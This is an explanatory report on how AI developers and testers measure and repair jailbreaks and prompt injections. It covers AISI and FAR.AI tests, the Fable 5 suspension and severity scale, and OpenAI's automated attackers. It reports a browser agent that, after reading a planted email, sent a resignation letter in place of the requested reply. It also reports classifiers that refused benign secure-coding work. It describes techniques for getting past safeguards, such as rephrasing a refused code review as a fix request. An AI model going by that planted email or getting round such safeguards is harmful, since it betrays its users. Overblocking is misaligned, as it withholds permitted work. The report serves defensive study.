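The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the computer security of ChatGPT agent, both through early access and in the released product. It found two software flaws that an attacker could combine with a prompt injection to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. OpenAI gave no comparable figure for AISI's jailbreaks. Those may well have taken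 longer to fix, since correcting faulty code doesn't require teaching a classifier to recognise new attacks.

### Bounties after release

OpenAI expected that people might still find universal jailbreaks after release. For ChatGPT agent, it opened a biological bug bounty to researchers it had invited or accepted by application. Participants had to get through a series of steps with one jailbreak strategy, much as in Anthropic's bounty.

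OpenAI also watches social media and looks for jailbreaks in biological requests from ordinary users. A remediation team checks that a reported jailbreak is reproducible and that the monitors missed it. The team then patches the automated systems, updates the tests and decides whether the main model needs retraining. The card sets no deadline for these steps. Like Anthropic, OpenAI assumes that a biological attacker would need the model for weeks or months.

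### Cyber jailbreaks in 2026

The defences did worse in AISI's later tests of GPT-5.6, which focused on cyberattacks. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card says that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model looked for software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit them, and they did not appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

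If testers find jailbreaks in every round, the number found does not show whether the system is improving. The time each one took would be more informative. If a jailbreak took ten hours of work in the first round and 100 in the last, that would be real progress, even though testers succeeded in both rounds. A developer could publish that figure for each round without revealing how the attacks work.

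OpenAI's own refusal scores for GPT-6 Astra do not show how long a skilled team would need to jailbreak it. SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra for one specific failure and did not find it, but that test was much narrower than a search for a universal jailbreak.

### How long an expert needs

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives a 40-fold increase in that time, based on only two tests. The experts took ten minutes to break the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break the later system's. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

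Much of that rise depends on the ten-minute figure. The tester broke the earlier system by finding and using a jailbreak that was already public, while the later system required a new one. The earlier system might have taken much longer to break if its developer had blocked the public jailbreak, so the comparison partly reflects whether each developer had dealt with known attacks. Two tests of unnamed systems are also too few to establish a trend. But the testers had probably become more skilled between the tests, in which case the figures understate the improvement.

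Safeguards within a single model also vary by type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Xander Davies described a model that took his team at AISI about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other kinds of harm. OpenAI had built GPT-5's two monitors to catch biological material, which helps explain how companies could get Molotov cocktail instructions from the model within a day of its release. The time needed to jailbreak recent models also varied between companies, from around 30 minutes to around five hours.

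Davies attributes the progress to the work companies put into safeguards, and doubts that smarter models become much safer on their own. A public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan supports this doubt: differences in the models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI suggests that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its monitor cannot.

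### Why more hours help

The longer it takes to find a jailbreak, the smaller the share of time a service is open to misuse. Suppose one expert looks for jailbreaks seven hours a day, the developer takes two days to detect and repair each one, and the expert then starts again. If each new jailbreak takes ten minutes to find, the service is open 99% of the time. At seven hours per jailbreak it is open 67% of the time, and at 70 hours, 17%. Seven hours is therefore still weak protection against a full-time expert, and the search would have to take ten times longer for a two-day repair to be reasonably effective.

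Few attackers are full-time experts, though. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff to develop a comparable attack. A longer search also gives the developer more chances to catch the attacker. Towards the end of its work with OpenAI in 2025, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags. OpenAI had exempted AISI from bans, but anyone else would probably have been banned before finishing and would have needed new accounts to continue.

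Delaying attackers has value beyond protecting a single service. The cost of building a model with a given ability tends to fall, so dangerous abilities eventually become available from developers with weak safeguards or none. Strong protection on the leading models gives governments and others time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". That time may be short, as AISI cites estimates that openly available models trail the leading proprietary ones by four to eight months.

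### FAR.AI's comparison of developers

AISI does not name the companies in its comparisons, but FAR.AI does. In July 2026, its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. The researchers combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 jailbreaks. A program chose the combinations at random for 1,000 of these, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

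The researchers tested the jailbreaks on harmful questions in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each jailbreak on eight questions per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 more questions and finally on the complete set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the complete set in at least one domain.

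| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked against Grok 4.5 and nearly half worked against Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert had not tailored them to either model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone at $24. These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend.

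The previous flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal for biology on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

The test could count zero jailbreaks even if some had worked. The automatic graders missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that human reviewers identified in a sample, and wrongly accepted 2% of the failures. If those error rates applied evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the questions to score 75%. The errors can't have been that even, since hundreds of jailbreaks passed, but the test could easily miss one that worked on two thirds of the questions, which would still be useful to someone planning an attack. The graders also did not check whether the answers were technically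 correct.

The sample was also small. FAR.AI's techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. If none of 1,000 random, representative combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. That is about 300,000 jailbreaks.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, because they cost too much to run on this scale. AISI's testers can adapt their attacks, which probably explains why they found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round while FAR.AI found none. FAR.AI may also have found none because it tested the released model, after OpenAI had fixed the flaws AISI reported, and because it asked for written answers instead of setting the model long tasks. OpenAI may also have had an advantage over Google and SpaceXAI, because FAR.AI had tested OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 and OpenAI could have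 learned from those attacks.

None of this is likely to reverse the ranking, because the gap between the two pairs of models is so large. Timm and colleagues believe that the best-protected models benefited from more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and that the others could catch up using publicly described defences. Before publication, they sent the companies an unredacted version of the report so the companies could correct errors and improve their safeguards. The published report includes no replies from the companies.

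### Automated search by AISI

UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that succeeded against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. AISI concluded that developers will struggle to stop such searches with better classifiers alone, as long as each classifier judges one exchange at a time. It recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests and using several layers of defence so that an attacker cannot concentrate on one.

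Each search took more than 600,000 requests, from accounts that were exempt from bans. A developer that examines traffic as a whole has a good chance of noticing that much activity long before it produces a jailbreak. AISI told both companies about the method before publishing, and both developed specific countermeasures. The method took months to create, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help, so casual attackers probably won't be able to use it for a while.

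### What testing before release can miss

Testers usually have days or weeks to attack a model, while the public can attack it for as long as it remains available. If a thousand people each spent a five-hour evening on the released system, they would match OpenAI's 5,000 hours of testing, though most would be less skilled.

A short test can miss a jailbreak by chance. Red-teamers needed about 100 hours for their single success against one of Anthropic's newer classifiers. If a skilled tester needs 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak, and discoveries come at random, a team that works for 80 hours, as FAR.AI did on GPT-5, has a 45% chance of finding none. Outsiders of equal skill who spent 1,000 hours on the same system would find ten on average. AISI's special access makes up for some of this difference, because its testers could see where the defences were weak.

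Repairs made just before release are harder to assess. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 card, AISI had shown that one jailbreak evaded every layer, but no one had had a chance to test a finished patch. A late patch may stop only the reported version of an attack, or block harmless requests that nobody tested. The developer can reduce these risks by releasing the model to a small group first, or by having the testers continue after launch, as AISI and OpenAI planned to do with ChatGPT agent.

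A developer could also release a system only if experts need at least a set number of hours to find each universal jailbreak, in a round of testing that begins after the last repair. This would be more practical than delaying the launch until a full round finds nothing. Under that stricter rule, OpenAI could not have released GPT-5.6 when it did, and AISI has yet to test a system that it could not break.

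## Claude Fable 5 in 2026: a jailbreak report, a withdrawal and a new classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak, and customers could not use it again until July 1. How long a repair takes usually depends on examples, training and testing. Here, Anthropic and the government also disagreed about whether there was anything serious to repair, and settling that disagreement may well have taken longer than the repair.

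### The safeguards at launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, these covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes another safeguard, meant to detect work on building frontier language models.

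When one of these classifiers fires, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers the request and the user sees a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A user whose harmless request triggers a classifier still gets a decent answer, which makes it easier for Anthropic to block requests more broadly. But an attacker also gets any answer Opus 4.8 gives, so the classifiers restrict access only to the abilities Fable 5 has beyond those of Opus 4.8, and preventing other misuse depends on Opus 4.8 and its own safeguards.

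Anthropic also set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. In July, Anthropic published the four categories behind this safety margin:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers aimed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), penetration testing | Block everything until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
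| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, managing patches | Allow, with some false positives |

Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary they have learned, so a small mistake can let a dangerous request through if the boundary sits right at the edge of the dangerous requests. When the classifier also blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, a prompt that slips just past the boundary gets only harmless help. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak, and distinguishes it from a universal jailbreak and from a narrow harmful one, which unblocks a single dangerous behaviour. On June 30, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

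A wide margin makes public jailbreak claims harder to interpret. Anyone who gets an answer to a harmless request that the classifiers normally block can truthfully say they got past the safeguards. The number of announced jailbreaks may therefore rise when a developer widens the margin, even though serious ones become harder to find.

Security professionals immediately noticed that the classifier blocked harmless requests. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, complaining that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Matt Suiche, another security researcher, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic lists secure coding as a benign use, so the classifier was wrong by the company's own standard.

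The tests before release were mostly encouraging. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. One external partner sent the model harmful single-turn requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. But CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), citing the system card, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak and judged its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The launch documents therefore suggested that a skilled team would probably find a jailbreak.

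### From release to withdrawal

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By June 11 | Pliny the Liberator publicly claims a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak found by Amazon researchers |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users |
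| June 14 | Senior Anthropic technical staff are in Washington for talks |
| June 16 | The talks end with the controls still in place |
| June 18 | Politico reports that the two sides are working on a deal |
| June 26 | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Pliny's claim got the most publicity. SecurityWeek reported that he used several AI agents to write the prompts and got answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic and the reporters who spoke to people on both sides trace the government's order to Amazon, though Hall blamed Pliny's jailbreak.

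Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the days after its release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what it had found. Jassy then mentioned it on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss something else, and the officials encouraged him to tell Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

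Sources disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told by phone at 1 p.m. Eastern time that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Their source close to Anthropic said the demand came without warning.

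Ninety minutes was too little time for a tested fix, because training and evaluating a new classifier could take that long before its release began. Anthropic could have met the deadline by withdrawing the model, or perhaps by sending a whole class of coding requests to Opus 4.8. The second option would also have rerouted many ordinary bug-fixing requests, one of the model's main uses, because the reported technique looked much like them.

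The official letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept calling the model and lost access at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

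The technique had been usable on the public service for less than four days, which is a good result in terms of exposure. The exposed share was zero for the next 18 days because the service was closed, but this meant customers could not use the model for 18 of its first 22 days. The exposed share of time does not account for this loss of access, so a developer that never released a model would get a perfect score.

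### What the Amazon report showed

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the fixes.

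Moussouris did not think this was a jailbreak. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that models must be able to give this kind of help if defenders are to keep up with attackers. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her argument is based on what the researchers did, which neither side seems to dispute.

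Her conclusion depends on which kinds of help the developer meant to block. Fable 5 refused one request and then did similar work when the researchers asked differently, which looks like a jailbreak. But Anthropic says it never considered finding simple flaws dangerous, and blocked some of that work only as part of the safety margin. On that view, the researchers got past the classifier but did not get any help that Anthropic considered dangerous.

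The exploit code is harder to dismiss. A single demonstration for a simple flaw is little help to an attacker, but exploit development is on Anthropic's list of high-risk uses that Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On June 30, it acknowledged the exploit and called the whole case borderline.

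Anthropic's main defence was that the results were unremarkable. After the suspension, it gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from an earlier generation. If Anthropic is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

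An administration official told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. The concern makes sense because a jailbreak of a strong model could unlock answers that a weak model cannot give, even if both give the same answer to an easy question. Haiku's ability to match the outputs in the report therefore does not show how Fable 5 would have responded to the same technique on more difficult code.

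The Amazon experiment could not answer that question either, because the software flaws it used were already known or the researchers had planted them. A better test would have used the technique on software with serious, undiscovered flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. After reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon for two weeks, Anthropic said that the technique had not exposed any capability unique to Mythos. It did not publish the tests behind that statement. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but Amazon and the government were in a position to contradict its claim.

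Other worries influenced the government. Nolan (2026) reported that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access to the model. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, report that Anthropic had given Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 that the administration had approved. Officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, denied any link to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration. Still, the Amazon report would probably have had less effect if Anthropic and the administration had trusted each other more.

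### What it means to fix a jailbreak

Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak, and that he thought the matter should be easy to resolve. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

People used the word "fix" to mean either blocking a particular jailbreak technique or preventing every jailbreak. A developer can train a classifier to recognise a particular technique, usually within days. But according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts said no known method could provide them, and Anthropic had said much the same at launch. Anthropic argued that if any narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, every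 leading developer would have to stop releasing models.

CNAS also considers a complete fix impossible, because a classifier learns its boundary from examples and no set of examples covers everything. Hall's count of 11 other working jailbreaks supports this view. If Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique on June 12, somebody else could still have jailbroken the model on June 13.

The government's complaint was more reasonable if officials meant only that Anthropic should have treated the report as urgent. Amazon had told Anthropic about the technique before the Friday deadline, and Anthropic argued about its severity instead of announcing a repair. A commitment to block the technique within a few days might have satisfied some officials. Willison quotes a report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that, without perfect resistance to jailbreaks, the solution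 might be an "attitude fix".

The government eventually accepted much less than perfect resistance to jailbreaks. It lifted the controls after Anthropic blocked the one technique, government testers examined the safeguards, and Anthropic promised to cooperate in several ways. The company will give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and share each new safeguard so they can test it. It also set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

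### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to target the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the remaining answers may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone would need 69 attempts for an even chance of getting at least one answer. Dozens of similar blocked requests from one account would be easy to notice.

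The 99% applies to the specific technique, which Anthropic knew about when it built the classifier. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, even the best guard let more attacks through once the researchers had modified them. Anthropic has published no comparable figure for modified versions of Amazon's technique. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's claim that the original safeguards were good, but it is little evidence of how much the new classifier improved them.

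The fix made Fable 5 worse at its main job, coding. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. This was almost unavoidable, because repairing a security flaw requires the same understanding of the code as finding one. A classifier that blocks people who use repair requests to find flaws will also block some who only want their code repaired.

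Anthropic has not said how long the classifier took to build, but it took at most 18 days, from the order on June 12 to the lifting of the controls on June 30. Those days also included CAISI's tests and talks between Anthropic and the government. The talks had reached an impasse by June 16, and by June 18 the two sides were also discussing a framework for judging future jailbreaks. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. That model has fewer cyber safeguards than Fable 5, so a new classifier for Fable 5 is very unlikely to have been the deciding factor in that decision.

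Anthropic had earlier estimated that adjusting a classifier takes 1 to 10 days, and this timeline is consistent with that. The 18 days include an unknown amount of time spent on negotiation, so they are a poor estimate of how long it would take to fix another jailbreak. They are better evidence of how long a model can stay offline when nobody has agreed beforehand what a developer must do to bring it back.

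### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic drew a similar lesson and began drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

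| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output speeds up even experts, well beyond what existing tools allow | Other tools or weaker models can do the same, or an expert must sort good outputs from bad |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try, with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
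| Discoverability | The technique is already public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

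Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In each version of the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the flaw. In two versions, set in December 2021, no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak is serious. In another, set in the present, the same jailbreak rates CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell and an attacker no longer needs the model to find it.

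By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the capability gain was zero, so the case would rate CJS-0. That rule is convenient for Anthropic, which proposed it during the dispute, but it is also sensible, because blocking something that anyone can get from a free model protects nobody. The scale would not have ended the argument in June, because officials who feared what else the technique could unlock would have disputed the rating, but both sides would at least have known which experiment to run.

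Reviewers may also raise the level when no fix is available in the near term, because a jailbreak can do more harm the longer it stays usable. If two jailbreaks are equally harmful per day, one that takes 60 days to fix has 30 times as long to cause damage as one that takes two. Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the last, so that difference could easily justify moving up by one level or more. A developer that fixes jailbreaks slowly would therefore see higher ratings for the same attacks, which gives it a reason to speed up.

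A jailbreak can also get a higher level if a single output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in common software, or if the jailbreak could be combined with others that are still open. Ratings can become outdated. A confidential technique scores zero for discoverability, then gets the full score once somebody posts it, so staff would have to rate open jailbreaks again as circumstances change.

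The draft does not set a repair deadline for each level. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. For less severe jailbreaks, customers and regulators cannot tell from the scale how soon to expect a fix.

CNAS had proposed its own four axes for rating jailbreaks on June 26, four days before Anthropic announced its scale. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, correspond roughly to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, describes whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task. It would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps. CNAS also wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce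 each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. In June, such tests would have let the government check for itself whether weaker models could do the same, possibly before it decided to act.

### Monitoring and the bounty

Anthropic also announced a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This could shorten the exposure window by a day or more when a report arrives at night or over a weekend. It would probably have made little difference in June, when Amazon's report reached the company promptly and the argument was about how serious the reported jailbreak was.

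Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme gives Anthropic a chance to respond to a finding before it reaches senior government officials.

Detection also depends on which data Anthropic can access. With Fable 5, it began keeping all customer data for 30 days, partly so that staff could investigate new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected. In September, Anthropic said in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it would offer a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud infrastructure and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic says this system will still detect misuse. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, which leaves Anthropic with less material for investigating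 any jailbreaks their users find.

### After the model's return

On July 4, Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported, as an online rumour, that a security researcher, Vitto Rivabella, had announced another successful jailbreak on X. Outsiders need the prompt to check whether a jailbreak is universal or only reaches the safety margin, but publishing it lets attackers use it. If the researcher instead gives the prompt privately to the developer or a government tester, they can check the claim without making the prompt public.

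Claims of a second withdrawal have no reliable support. Anthropic was still updating Fable 5's safeguards in August, and its later cost estimates use four weeks of customer data from that month. FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak, but they don't rule out one that a skilled person developed specifically for Fable 5.

Anthropic then began to narrow what the classifiers blocked. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to the weaker model, because building a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related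 fallbacks to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

That work took "several weeks", even though retraining a classifier can take less than an hour. Most of the effort probably went into deciding what the classifier should block and checking the result. A fix that only blocks more requests can skip much of this, which helps explain why developers can make a classifier stricter faster than they can make it more accurate. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less from the change than people asking about their lab results.

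Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic expected the new model's cyber safeguards to interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less often per session than the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, though it still hands requests for exploits and penetration testing to an Opus model. Any user could therefore ask Fable 5.1 to do most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, less than three months earlier. Only the exploit demonstration would still be off limits.

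Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, according to its *System Card* (2026). The safeguards can still interrupt users less often than before if the classifier has become more accurate and the list of blocked activities is shorter. They remain more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, which is less capable.

The system card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Critical is the highest of five levels on the CJS scale, so this doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high or medium. In Franco's tests, which covered many kinds of harmful request, Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. The number of open jailbreaks at each level, along with repair times, would show much better whether Anthropic is keeping ahead of attackers.

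## Automated attack search used to update AI agents: ChatGPT Atlas and Gemini

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot types the prompts, so the developer can look for suspicious users and ban them. In a prompt injection, the user is usually honest, and the attack is in something the AI agent reads for them, such as a web page, email or shared document.

This can happen because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page as one long input. Developers train models to rank these sources by priority, so that text on a web page never overrides the user. But a model learns this ranking from examples, so some wordings still get around it, just as some wordings get around the model's refusals.

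An agent working in someone's browser can do most of what that person can do, including sending money and deleting files. Training it to refuse harmful requests helps only a little, because an attack can use actions that are normally harmless, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one of the company's own tests, in which a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

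In that case the attack had to succeed only once to do its damage, so a quick repair could not have interrupted it partway, which is how Anthropic hopes to disrupt biological weapons projects. A developer that acts only after a prompt injection has harmed someone cannot prevent that harm, and one planted page can reach many agents before anybody complains. Developers therefore have a strong reason to find injections before attackers do.

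### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type. OpenAI launched it in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported on October 23 that several people had already posted working prompt injections on social media. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company had built rapid response systems to detect and block attack campaigns.

On December 22, OpenAI explained that it also searches for attacks itself, using a language model trained as an attacker through reinforcement learning. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version. Training then reinforces the attempts that succeeded.

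According to OpenAI, most earlier automated testing had found only simple failures, such as an agent printing a particular phrase or making one wrong tool call. The new attacker could get an agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trains an updated agent model against the automated attacker, focusing on attacks that still succeed. Staff also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI can use attacks by real criminals in the same way. In December, the company had just sent all Atlas users a retrained agent model and stronger safeguards, after its automated attacker discovered a new class of prompt injection.

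OpenAI did not publish how long this cycle took or how often attacks succeeded before and after the update, so its December account does not show how well the method worked. It expected that prompt injection would probably never be fully "solved". Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug". The following August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* that a hidden command had got past the defences of Atlas and other AI browsers.

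### GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

OpenAI published figures in July 2026 for a much larger attacker, GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes training it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time. In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red may change one thing the defender reads, such as a search result or a file. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Automatic checks throw out attacks that change anything a real attacker could not reach.

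In smaller trial runs, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy, fell as the defender learned to resist, and rose again with the next strategy. The attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks when it trained against only one defender, while training against many made it look for the weaknesses of each.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from outside its training, taken from a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the model found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Some of that advantage comes from being able to try an attack, see the result and revise it. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did much better once it could practise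 on the defender. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, its leading model that summer. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest | None succeeded |
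| New attacks by GPT-Red in the contest's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions | 0.05% succeeded |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole type of task kept out of training | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

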